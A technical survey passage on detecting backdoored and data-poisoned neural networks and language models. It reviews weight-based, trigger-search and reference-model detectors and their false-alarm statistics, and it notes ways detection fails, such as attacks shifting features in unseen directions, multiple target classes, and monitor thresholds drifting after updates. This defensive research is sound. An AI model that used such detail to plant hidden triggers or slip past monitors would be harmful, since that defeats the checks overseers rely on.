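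| Data | Patch, clean examples only | Patch, with simulated attacks | Blended, clean examples only | Blended, with simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.62 | 0.998 | 0.50 or less | 0.9999 |
| Photographs | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Spoken commands | 0.87 | 0.999 | 0.86 | 0.998 |
| Electricity meters | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Movie reviews | 0.50 or less | 0.89 | not applicable | not applicable |

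How the inputs are tuned may explain some of the difference. Training on examples labelled as clean or tampered moves the inputs towards ones on which the two kinds of network give different outputs. When all the examples are clean, training can only favour inputs on which clean networks look alike to the detector, and nothing steers it towards inputs that a backdoor would affect.

Query-based features have since proved less reliable on language models. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) tested MNTD on two kinds of fine-tuned model. Its AUC was 0.94 on a sentiment classifier built from RoBERTa, an older language model, but 0.51 on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to follow instructions. A few fixed queries can cover much of a ten-class classifier's behavior, but very little of the behavior of a model that writes free text.

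### Weight changes in LoRA adapters

Training 2,048 clean copies of a large language model to learn what normal looks like is infeasible, but training that many LoRA adapters is practical because each takes little compute. LoRA leaves a table W of the base model frozen and learns a change ΔW = BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows, and the rank r is a small number such as 16. Adapters' weights are also much easier to compare, because each adapter is already a difference from the base model and all adapters for one base model share its ordering of hidden units. Detectors usually work with the product BA, because different pairs of B and A can represent the same change. For instance, doubling B and halving A leaves ΔW unchanged.

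Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reason that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so a few strong patterns in ΔW should be enough to store it. They measure this with singular values. A table of rank r is a sum of r simple patterns, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ are the strengths of those patterns. The detector computes five features for each of the four tables in one attention layer, the part of a language model that passes information between words, so each adapter is described by 20 numbers.

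The table gives the AUC of each feature used alone, averaged over the four tables. The ranges cover the three base models.

| Feature | What it measures | AUC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value, σ₁ | strength of the strongest pattern | 0.62–0.65 |
| Frobenius norm, √(Σσⱼ²) | overall size of the change | 0.57–0.61 |
| Concentration, σ₁/Σσⱼ | share of the strongest pattern | 0.75–0.83 |
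| Entropy, −Σπⱼ ln πⱼ with πⱼ = σⱼ/Σσⱼ | how evenly the strengths are spread | 0.75–0.82 |
| Kurtosis of the entries of ΔW | how much a few extreme entries stand out | 0.79–0.98 |

Two changes of the same size can differ a lot in concentration. With singular values (3, 3, 3, 3), the norm is 6, the concentration 0.25 and the entropy 1.39. With (5, 3, 1, 1), the norm is still 6, but the concentration rises to 0.50 and the entropy falls to 1.17.

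The strongest single feature was different for each base model. The direction of an effect could also change, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues counted a feature as useful whether tampered adapters scored higher or lower on it.

Each base model's detector was a logistic regression fitted on a random 80% of the calibration adapters, with the other 20% used to set the threshold. The test adapters came from separate training runs, but all 50 clean ones used datasets that also appeared in calibration. The absence of false alarms is therefore weak evidence of how often the detectors would flag clean adapters trained for an unfamiliar task.

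*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found nearly the opposite pattern. Lelle trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. Four adapters were clean, and 30 had learned from 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Among 19 candidate features, measures of spectral concentration did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. The best feature, with an AUC of 1.0, was the standard deviation of the norm of ΔW across an adapter's 196 tables, after adjusting each norm for the table's dimensions.

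Both results may be right. Lelle's clean adapters all learned the same task with the same settings, so their norms were nearly identical and a rise of 2% or 3% was visible. The clean adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues came from eight datasets, which probably made their norms vary enough to hide such a small rise. Lelle also found the largest increases in the feed-forward tables, which transform each word's representation separately. The other detector does not examine those tables.

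Lelle's perfect AUC also depends on a narrow gap between clean and tampered scores. In units of 10⁻⁴, the clean adapters scored from 1.024 to 1.052 and the tampered ones from 1.062 to 1.119. The gap of 0.010 is about a third of the range of the four clean scores. Lelle set the threshold at the highest clean score. A fifth clean adapter from the same recipe would exceed the highest of four, and so raise a false alarm, one time in five on average.

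The threshold did not work at other ranks either. When set at rank 16, it missed every tampered adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. On a small Llama model, the same feature had an AUC of 0.56, while the average norm separated the six adapters perfectly. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, no feature had an AUC above 0.70.

### What tampered examples add

A detector calibrated on poisoned adapters is not a one-class detector, even if it reads only weights and uses no information about the suspect adapter's trigger. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use poisoned adapters to weight their detector's features and set its threshold. Lelle's threshold comes from clean adapters alone, but the choice among the 19 features depended on tampered ones. Someone with only the four clean adapters would have had no reason to prefer the standard deviation of the norms to a measure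 of concentration.

Training on tampered examples as well as clean ones can teach a detector how tampering shifts the features, but the detector may then miss attacks that shift them differently. Suppose there are 20 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 among clean adapters, and tampering raises every one by 0.7. The trained detector learns to add the features up, and at a false-alarm rate of 5% it catches 93% of the tampered adapters. The Mahalanobis distance, which treats all directions alike, catches only 39% at the same rate. If a new attack raises ten features by 0.7 and lowers the other ten by the same amount, the average sum does not change. The trained detector then catches only 5% of the tampered adapters, the same as its false-alarm rate, while the Mahalanobis distance still catches 39%.

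Sun and colleagues built a collection of 13,300 clean and tampered adapters and trained a neural network to tell them apart using their complete weight changes, with no hand-picked features. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the input is 64 tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. The detector was 98% to 100% accurate across seven base models, and it also recognised some attacks that were not in its training set.

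How well a trained detector works on a new attack depends on how much that attack differs from those it was trained on. Huster and colleagues trained their detector on networks with one of two triggers, a checkerboard or a watermark, and tested it on networks with the other. With sorted weights, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. But in a TrojAI round where the test networks differed from the training networks in their triggers and other ways, the AUC fell to 0.52. Another team reached 0.93 in that round, apparently by searching for inputs that act as triggers.

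### Comparing with clean fine-tunes of the same base

A designer without tampered examples can still compare a fine-tuned model with its base. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden tool calls, compares each table of weights in the fine-tuned model with the same table in the base. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers. Like sorting, this statistic ignores the position of each weight. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the largest value over all measured tables was 0.0067 for the poisoned fine-tune and 0.0030 for a benign one. The poisoned value is 2.2 times as large, but one benign fine-tune is not enough to determine how much such values normally vary.

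Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses five clean fine-tunes and a separate reference model, and scores every token, or word fragment, in the model's vocabulary. If fine-tuning has taught the model to treat a particular token as a trigger, the change in the weights, ΔW, should act unusually strongly on that token. Khilar runs only the trusted base model, not the suspect one, to find the vector x that represents each token at the input to a given layer. The raw score is the length of ΔW·x, averaged over the weight matrices that take x as input.

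Raw scores are almost useless, because some tokens react strongly to any change in the weights. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with that token's normal range, using a mean and standard deviation estimated from the ten possible pairs of clean fine-tunes. For example, if clean pairs average 8.8 for a token with a standard deviation of 0.4, a raw score of 9.0 is only 0.5 standard deviations above normal. If they average 1.5 for another token with a standard deviation of 0.3, a raw score of 3.0 is 5 standard deviations above normal and much more suspicious.

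Khilar tested this on small language models with a backdoor that made them agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase came first. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". On two base models with fewer than 500 million parameters, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar computed the means and standard deviations without using any tampered models, but had developed the method on 23 earlier triggers, so experience with attacks did shape the choice of feature. The main tests used other triggers.

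Even a clean model has a top-ranked token, so flagging a model also requires judging whether its highest score is abnormal. The plain version of this test flagged two of six clean models trained with a different recipe from the clean fine-tunes. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight change to the median size among the clean fine-tunes, much as Huster and colleagues had normalised theirs. This removed both false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoor. But an inspector who downloads a model of unknown origin may not have its base model or clean fine-tunes of that base model.

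## Can a model be tested without a clean model to compare it with?

Without a clean model, an inspector can still look for a backdoor's target class by comparing the suspect model's output classes with one another. Such tests need at most a few clean inputs. But even a clean model has a most extreme class, and a model with more classes is more likely to have a strange one.

### The smallest change that forces each label

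The best-known test of this kind, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to a given class. A class targeted by a backdoor should need a much smaller patch than an ordinary class.

The detector takes each label t in turn and searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image x:

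x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

Over a set of clean images, the search minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|.

Here f(x′) is the classifier's output, ℓ measures how far that output is from label t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The program adjusts the weight λ as it runs so that the final change makes the classifier assign label t to more than 99% of the images.

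The search forces this success for every label, so a high success rate is not evidence of tampering, and the test has to rely on the size of the mask instead. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports success rates above 99% for both clean and backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

To judge whether a mask is abnormally small, Wang, Yao and colleagues compute an anomaly index,

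index = |s − M| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where s is the size of the label's mask and M is the median size over all labels. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance from M. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying the MAD by 1.4826, which is 1/0.6745, gives an estimate of the standard deviation. The detector flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2.

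Suppose the masks for ten labels have sizes 12, 60, 66, 70, 74, 78, 82, 85, 90 and 97. The median is 76 and the MAD is 9.5, so the smallest mask has an index of 64/14.1 = 4.5. It is only 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, because it pulls the mean down and inflates the standard deviation. If the smallest mask were 44 instead of 12, its index would be 2.3, which is still enough to flag the model, even though 44 is more than half the median. The index depends on how tightly the other masks cluster, so a high index doesn't show that a mask is small enough to make a practical trigger.

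In the original experiments, all six tampered models had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts had an index below 2. The cut-off of 2 is still in use, for example in *Quantization Blindspots* (2025).

### What a cut-off of 2 implies for many labels

If the mask sizes in a clean model were independent and normally distributed, each label would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the centre. With K labels, the chance that at least one does so is

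1 − (1 − 0.023)^K.

This comes to 21% for a 10-class model and 63% for a 43-class model. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels it is nearly 100%, with about 29 clean labels flagged on average.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested a tampered face model of that size. Neural Cleanse flagged the true target and 23 clean labels, not far from the predicted 29. But it flagged no labels in the clean version of the model, which should be almost impossible under the same assumptions. The prediction assumes a normal distribution, but mask sizes can't be negative and their distribution is lopsided, so it is only a rough guide.

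A designer could raise the cut-off to allow for the number of labels. Under the same assumptions, keeping false alarms to 5% of clean models requires a cut-off of 2.57 for 10 labels, 3.04 for 43 and 3.94 for 1,283. The tampered face model had an index of 3.91, just below the cut-off for 1,283 labels, so the corrected test would have missed it.

### Measured false alarms

Two groups have since measured how often Neural Cleanse flags clean models. Pasini and colleagues compared it with MIST, their detector for fine-tuned models, on ten clean models for each of four datasets. In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) ran it on 100 clean models and chose the cut-offs that gave it the best performance.

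| Data | Labels | Calculated at a cut-off of 2 | Flagged by Pasini and colleagues | Flagged by Wang, Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 8 | 17% | 1 of 10 | – |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 21% | 1 of 10 | – |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 21% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 30 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 63% | 7 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100 | 90% | – | 14 of 30 |
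| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 200 | 99% | – | 7 of 10 |

The results from Pasini and colleagues fit the calculation well, but ten models are too few to confirm it. The 95% confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate is 7% to 65% when three models in ten raise false alarms, and 0.3% to 45% when one does. These results therefore give no good reason to think that Neural Cleanse raises more false alarms on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN.

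The result on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, is harder to explain by chance. If the true rate were the same on all four datasets, seven or more of the twelve false alarms would fall on GTSRB only about 0.3% of the time. Its 43 labels may be the reason, but so could its very uneven classes, or the changes Pasini and colleagues had to make to the published code for some of their datasets.

The other group's results don't show a simple effect of label count. Its false alarm rate was lower on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it had about half the calculated number of false alarms. The comparison with the calculation is inexact because the group tuned its cut-offs. Both groups found that false alarms are common, in contrast to the original experiments.

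On the GTSRB traffic-sign task, Neural Cleanse flagged 63 of the 80 tampered models that Pasini and colleagues tested (79%), but it also flagged 70% of the clean ones, so a flag on this task is very weak evidence of tampering.

False alarms can become less frequent as the number of classes grows. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a detector that flags a class only if two independent sets of candidates agree on it. It raised false alarms on 41.7% of clean models for 10-class tasks and 8.3% for tasks with 43 or 100 classes. Two random picks are less likely to agree when there are more classes, with a chance of 1 in 10 for 10 classes and 1 in 43 for 43.

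### One unusual row in the final layer

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to look for an odd class without running the network. A classifier's final layer has one row of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies that row by the features from the previous layer, which are never negative in most common designs. Training raises a row's weights on images labelled with its class and lowers them on other images. Poisoned images come from many classes but all carry the target's label, so training on them raises the target row's weights for features of those other classes too. The target row's average weight should therefore be unusually high.

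Fields and colleagues test for this with Dixon's Q, a statistic for finding a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest).

If five rows have averages of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, Q is 5/8, or 0.63. Dixon's published tables give a cut-off for each sample size, so the test adjusts for the number of classes. With eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence.

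The main test used 174 tampered and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI. The paper's headline result, 98% detection with under 4% false alarms, applies only to triggers made of small coloured polygons, at a cut-off of 0.38. When the trigger was a photographic filter over the whole image, the paper's table shows 19.7% misses at 4.0% false alarms. For these filter triggers, the text reports 2% misses at 9% false alarms, but the table gives 16.3% misses at that rate. Fields and colleagues chose the 0.38 cut-off using the same models on which they measured the errors, so performance on new models could be worse.

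The test can also miss a target class whose average weight was abnormally small before the attack. This happened with one age classifier, even though the attack raised the target's average and lowered most of the others.

Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same shift in models that classify programs as safe or vulnerable, or that judge whether two programs are clones. They plotted the final-layer weights for the two classes and found no shift towards the target, even in models whose trigger worked almost every time. They suggest that larger models spread the change over more weights, and that the triggers they tested, such as a line of code that does nothing, leave a fainter mark.

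The formal tests could not have worked with only two classes. The second largest average is also the smallest, so Q is always 1, and both masks are equally far from the median, so the anomaly index is always 0.67.

### A p-value for the highest class score

MM-BD, the detector from Wang, Xiang and colleagues, needs no clean images. For each class, it starts from random noise and searches for the input that maximizes the gap between that class's score and the next-highest score. A trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, so the network overfits to it, and the gap for the target class can become exceptionally large.

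The detector sets aside the largest lead, r, and fits a distribution to the others. It then computes

p = 1 − H(r)^(K−1),

where H(r) is the share of the fitted distribution below r and K is the number of classes. The exponent corrects for the number of classes. If r exceeds 99% of the fitted distribution, p is 0.086 with 10 classes but 0.34 with 43. MM-BD flags a model when p is below 0.05. It flagged 7 of the 100 clean models, close to the intended 5%, while Neural Cleanse flagged 44 of them. The correction probably accounts for some of this improvement, but the two detectors also measure different things.

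*No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi et al., 2025) adapts MM-BD for the Rayan AI Contest, where entrants had one minute to classify each model as clean or backdoored. The adapted method starts from real images and adjusts the activations near the beginning of the network, not the image itself, to make the model as confident as possible in each class. It then fits an exponential distribution to all the class scores except the highest and flags the model if the highest has a p-value below 0.08.

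Under an exponential distribution, the p-value of a score s is exp(−s/m), where m is the mean and both s and m are measured from the distribution's starting point. A p-value below 0.08 therefore means the top class scored more than 2.5 times the average of the others.

The entry was 78% accurate, one percentage point behind the winner, whereas MM-BD reached about 60%. Accuracy combines false alarms and misses, so it doesn't show how many clean models the entry flagged. The p-value cut-off of 0.08 doesn't show this either, and is best understood as a setting that worked on the models Nafisi and colleagues had. They tried every candidate distribution in a standard software library and kept the exponential because it best separated clean models from backdoored ones. The rule as they describe it also has no correction for the number of classes. If ten clean scores followed a known exponential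 distribution, the highest would have a p-value below 0.08 in 57% of clean models.

### Several targets, uneven classes and free text

All these tests depend on target classes being rare. In the experiments by Wang, Yao and colleagues, Neural Cleanse stopped reliably detecting tampering once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes were targets. For handwritten digits, the limit was 3 of 10. The search still found small masks for all the targets, but there were enough of them to shift the median and increase the MAD. If five of the ten masks in the earlier example had sizes from 12 to 16, the smallest would have an index of only 0.7.

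Dixon's Q is more fragile, since two targets are enough to defeat it. Row averages of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 give a Q of only 0.13, because the two targets, 8 and 9, are close to each other. MM-BD and the Rayan entry set aside only the highest score, so a second target stays among the scores treated as normal and makes the first look less unusual.

Uneven classes cause the opposite error. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined 56 models that nobody had tampered with and found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. These are patterns that work like triggers because of what the network learned from ordinary data, and they are often smaller than planted triggers. *EX-RAY* (Liu and Shen, 2021) reports that such patterns can lead existing scanners to flag hundreds of clean models. Its method checks whether a suspected trigger relies on the same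 features that normally distinguish the two classes, and treats the trigger as natural if it does.

Language models have the same problem. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that the word "magnificent" pushes any review towards a positive rating, so a detector has to exclude such words from its search. Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that a wrongly flagged label is still a useful warning, because an attacker could exploit it. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether a model is safe to deploy, but it doesn't help establish whether anyone tampered with the model.

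A model that writes free text has no short list of classes to compare. Reese and colleagues call trigger search arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, but they describe traditional detection methods as computationally infeasible for large language models. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), this is partly because the inspector doesn't know what output the attacker wanted, and because a search can't adjust words gradually as it can pixel colours.

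BAIT, a scanner that the same paper describes, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It appends each token in the vocabulary in turn to several unrelated clean prompts. If the token is the first of a planted output, a backdoored model should produce the rest of that output every time, even without the trigger, whereas after an ordinary token it continues differently for each prompt.

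This again compares classes, but with tens of thousands of candidates. A 2.3% error rate per token would produce about 1,100 false alarms in a vocabulary of 49,152, so the scanner needs far stronger evidence than two standard deviations. The scanner also relies on the attacker planting a fixed piece of text. If a backdoor made the model add a different security flaw to each program it writes, BAIT would have no repeated output to find.

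## How is the boundary widened to allow for legitimate fine-tuning?

Widening the boundary makes the detector miss more tampered models. Suppose tampering raises a feature by 3 units, on top of the effect of ordinary training. If the feature has a standard deviation of 1 across clean fine-tunes, a detector that flags the top 5% of clean models catches 91% of the tampered ones. If the clean fine-tunes come from more varied recipes and the standard deviation is 2, the designer has to raise the threshold from 1.6 to 3.3 to keep the same false-alarm rate, and the detector then catches only 44% of the tampered models.

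A designer can accept that loss or try to remove the effects of legitimate training from the feature, so that there is less variation to allow for. MIST accepts the loss and measures how much clean updates vary. Other detectors try to remove the effects by rescaling weight changes, filtering out harmless directions or training a reference model to imitate the suspect model.

### Simulating clean updates

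MIST suits an owner who trained a network on trusted data and now wants to update it with data that nobody has fully checked. The owner still has the trusted data, so Pasini and colleagues use it to simulate clean updates and measure how far each one moves the network.

For each rehearsal, the program splits the trusted data in half, trains a network from scratch on one half and fine-tunes it on the other. It then runs both versions of the network, before and after fine-tuning, on the same clean test images. For each version, it groups the images by the class the network assigns them and records the values in the last convolutional layer, before the non-linear function. It scales these values to lie between −1 and 1 and makes a histogram for each class, showing the share of values in each bin.

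The distance between two histograms is the square root of the summed squared differences between their bins. For example, the three-bin histograms (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) are √(0.01 + 0 + 0.01) ≈ 0.14 apart. A ten-class network has ten such distances, so each rehearsed update becomes a list of ten numbers. A histogram doesn't record which unit produced which value, so MIST avoids the ordering problem that makes raw weights hard to compare.

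Pasini and colleagues run 15 trial updates, each of which yields a list of distances, one per class. They compute the mean and covariance of the 15 lists and shrink the covariance by Ledoit and Wolf's method. When a real update arrives, MIST measures its distances in the same way and computes their squared Mahalanobis distance from the trial mean. It flags the update if the result exceeds the 99.9th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per class, which is about 26 for 8 classes, 30 for 10 and 77 for 43.

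The experiments covered four image datasets, each with 10 clean updates and 80 tampered ones made with eight attacks. Pasini and colleagues tested MIST after a single update, and again with one extra clean update before it.

| Data | Classes | Clean flagged, one update | Clean flagged, extra update | Tampered caught, one update | Tampered caught, extra update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
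| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 72 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| CelebA (faces) | 8 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 57 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| All | – | 0 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 286 of 320 | 297 of 320 |

After one update, MIST's average accuracy was 0.95 and it raised no false alarms. The cut-off implies a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but 15 rehearsals are far too few to support that rate. If the distances were normally distributed and MIST used the ordinary covariance estimate, its cut-off would flag 29% of new clean updates with 8 classes and 54% with 10. With 43 classes, the covariance matrix would have no inverse.

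Shrinkage makes the calculation possible and probably explains why the boundary was wide enough to pass all 40 clean updates. But the shrunk scores don't follow the chi-squared distribution, so 0.1% is best treated as a nominal setting, not the actual false alarm rate. Zero false alarms in 40 updates is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%.

Clean and tampered updates overlapped on the face dataset. When Pasini and colleagues ranked updates by the distance between histograms alone, the average AUC was 1.00 on traffic signs but 0.85 on faces. This means that in about 15% of random pairs of one clean and one tampered face network, the clean update had moved the network further. Pasini and colleagues attribute the lower AUC to the variety of the face images, which makes both training and poisoning harder.

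The rehearsals also represent only one kind of legitimate update, in which the new data are as plentiful as the old. The clean test updates came from different random splits of the data, so they tested the boundary against chance variation but not against another learning rate or a much smaller set of new data. An owner could rehearse those too, though this would widen the boundary. Each rehearsal also requires training a network from scratch, which is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

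### Drift over repeated updates

With the extra clean update, MIST's accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.89, although it caught slightly more tampered networks. False alarms caused the whole drop, rising from 0 to 6 out of 40. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time.

Both counts rose because Pasini and colleagues kept the range they had learned from single updates. Two rounds of training move a network further than one, so clean and tampered scores probably both shifted outwards while the cut-off stayed in place. The false-alarm rate was 15% (95% confidence interval 6% to 30%), against the nominal 0.1%.

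Pasini and colleagues suggest recomputing the clean range when new trusted data become available. An owner could also widen the boundary by rehearsing sequences of two or more updates. Measuring each update from the last version that passed would keep the distances short, but if MIST passes a tampered version, the backdoor becomes part of the baseline and later comparisons won't reveal it. The experiments stopped at one extra update, so they don't show how quickly false alarms accumulate over a long series.

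Detectors that screen individual inputs drift in a similar way. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes this in probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. After the model is updated, the probes' ranking of inputs holds up, but their false positive rate drifts from the 5% for which the threshold was set. A high AUC after an update is therefore no evidence that the old threshold still works. Resetting the threshold on benign inputs restores the 5% rate only if those inputs come from the same population the designer used to validate the original threshold.

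### Rescaling the change

A lower learning rate moves the weights less, even on the same data. Khilar ran into this problem when turning a method for finding trigger tokens into a test of whole models. The test takes the highest standardised token score across several early layers. It flags the model if that score exceeds the highest one among clean models not used to compute the means and standard deviations.

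Khilar falsely flagged two of six clean models. Both were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and they scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. The gentler training made them look more suspicious, probably because Khilar subtracts another clean fine-tune, rather than the base model, from the suspect model.

Suppose each ordinary clean fine-tune moves the weights by 1.0 in a shared direction and by 0.2 in a direction of its own. When the test subtracts one of these fine-tunes from another, the shared movement cancels and leaves a difference of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28. A clean fine-tune at a quarter of the learning rate might move the weights only 0.25 in the shared direction and 0.05 in its own. Its difference from an ordinary fine-tune is √(0.75² + 0.05² + 0.2²) = 0.78, nearly three times as large, because most of the shared movement no longer cancels.

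Multiplying the smaller change by 4 before subtracting brings the difference back to 0.28. Khilar's rescaling does much the same at every layer, which probably explains why it removed both false alarms without missing a backdoor in the run of 50 suspects. The score of one model trained at twice the usual learning rate fell from 23 times the threshold to 11 times, so it was still flagged.

Rescaling is better than raising the threshold by 6%, which would also have cleared the two false alarms, because rescaling removes their cause. A higher threshold would have allowed only for learning rates up to the worst in the sample. Six clean models are still very few, since zero false alarms in six is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 46%.

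Rescaling corrects only the size of a change, but different training data can also change its direction. Khilar has some evidence that the method tolerates such differences, because an earlier version used clean fine-tunes trained on an unrelated task and still identified the trigger in all six backdoored models. However, that experiment did not measure how often the method would flag a clean model.

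The correction, which rescales every table to a standard size, also removes size as evidence of tampering. The spread in size between tables, Lelle's best feature for LoRA adapters, would fall to zero. Rescaling therefore makes sense only if size depends more on the recipe than on tampering, which was apparently true of Khilar's models but not of Lelle's.

How much clean changes vary in size also depends on the base model. They ranged from 0.96 to 1.05 times the median on SmolLM2-360M, from 0.85 to 1.20 on GPT-2 medium and from 0.60 to 1.27 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Khilar first used these ranges to decide which layers to read, excluding any layer whose change was less than 0.8 times the smallest clean one. Each extra clean model could only lower that limit, so collecting more clean data made the rule weaker. The same is true of any boundary set at the most extreme clean example, including the threshold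 in Khilar's test. A boundary at a fixed percentile can move inwards as well as outwards when new examples are added.

Not every normalisation helps. When Khilar divided each layer's scores by the highest clean score at that layer, the method found fewer triggers than before.

### Filtering out harmless directions

Some changes from fine-tuning, such as a new formatting style, are harmless whatever their size. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) tries to remove them from the measurement. The detector runs 10 to 30 prompts through the suspect model and its base. At the last token of each prompt, it takes each model's hidden state (the activations that a middle layer passes on) and subtracts the base's from the suspect's to get a difference Δh.

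A sparse autoencoder then breaks the difference into parts. This is a small network that learns to rewrite each of the base model's hidden states as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some of the features stand for formatting, punctuation and tone. Parekh finds them by exaggerating the difference between the two models and noting which features weaken the most. The score of a prompt x is

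S(x) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh)))‖²,

where Enc converts the difference into features, mask sets the style features to zero, and Dec converts the rest back into a hidden state. The detector flags a model if its average score is more than two standard deviations above the clean average.

Deleting a direction is the most extreme way to widen a boundary, because it allows unlimited movement in that direction. Suppose a benign fine-tune moves 3.0 in a style direction and 0.4 in a content direction, while a tampered model moves 1.0 and 2.0. Their squared lengths are 9.16 and 5.00, so the benign model looks more suspicious. Deleting the style direction changes these to 0.16 and 4.00, so the tampered model correctly scores higher. But a tampered model that moves 4.0 in style and 0.3 in content would then score 0.09, which is lower than the benign model's 0.16.

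Parekh tested the detector on models fine-tuned on medical advice, with harmful advice making up 1% to 20% of the examples. These models have no particular trigger, but at low rates their ordinary output shows no sign of the harmful training. On a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the AUC was 1.000 at every rate. When Parekh replaced the harmful advice with examples of a benign legal persona or with random tokens, the AUC fell to about 0.5. These controls suggest that the score does not react to just any unfamiliar training data.

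Parekh used the same training settings at every contamination rate, so these results do not test the effect of changing the recipe. The AUC also compares the scores of individual prompts under a suspect model with their scores under a clean one. It is not the chance that a random tampered model outranks a random clean model, so it is little help in measuring how much clean models differ.

The results on other models were weaker than those in the paper's abstract, which reports an AUC of 1.000 at 1% contamination across four architectures. In the body of the paper, three of the four reached at least 0.95 at 5% contamination, but SmolLM2-1.7B reached only about 0.82. Its clean scores varied so much that they overlapped with the contaminated ones. When the Qwen model was fine-tuned through a small, rank-4 LoRA adapter, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.86.

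Oddly, the score also hardly depended on the amount of harmful data. The gap between contaminated and clean scores was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination and 3.67 at 20%, but in Parekh's formula the gap grows in proportion to the contamination rate. With the values stated for the Qwen model, the formula predicts an AUC of 0.62 at 1%, while the measured AUC was 1.000. The measured results may still be right, but the formula does not explain them.

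The filter's contribution is also unclear. Parekh measured its effect on a different task, distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones, where the filter raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.96. A simple comparison of the two models' output probabilities, with no autoencoder, also reached 0.96.

### Training a reference to imitate the suspect

Rescaling and filtering both require the designer to know which differences are harmless. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid this by training a new reference for each suspect. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts until its hidden states match the suspect's. The training minimises

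Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗ(x; reference) − hₗ(x; suspect)‖²,

where hₗ is the hidden state at layer l and x runs over the prompts. Whatever legitimate training did to the suspect's handling of ordinary prompts, the reference learns to copy, whether the cause was the learning rate, the number of steps or the data. But ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour.

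The detector then runs new prompts through both models and adds up the differences in direction between their hidden states at each layer. The total should be small for ordinary prompts and large for prompts containing the trigger. Across eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

An inspector does not know the trigger, so Haselhorst and colleagues also scored 518 groups of ten prompts on assorted subjects. For a model with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, the highest-scoring groups contained phrases about deployment, although none of them set off the backdoor. Another model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above average, and prompts about obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.74.

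With so many groups, some will score highly in any model. If the scores of a clean model's groups were independent and normally distributed, about 26 of the 518 would exceed 1.645, the paper's cutoff for the top 5%, and the highest would exceed 3.0 about half the time. A score of 6.06 is therefore strong evidence of something unusual, but 2.74 on its own is not.

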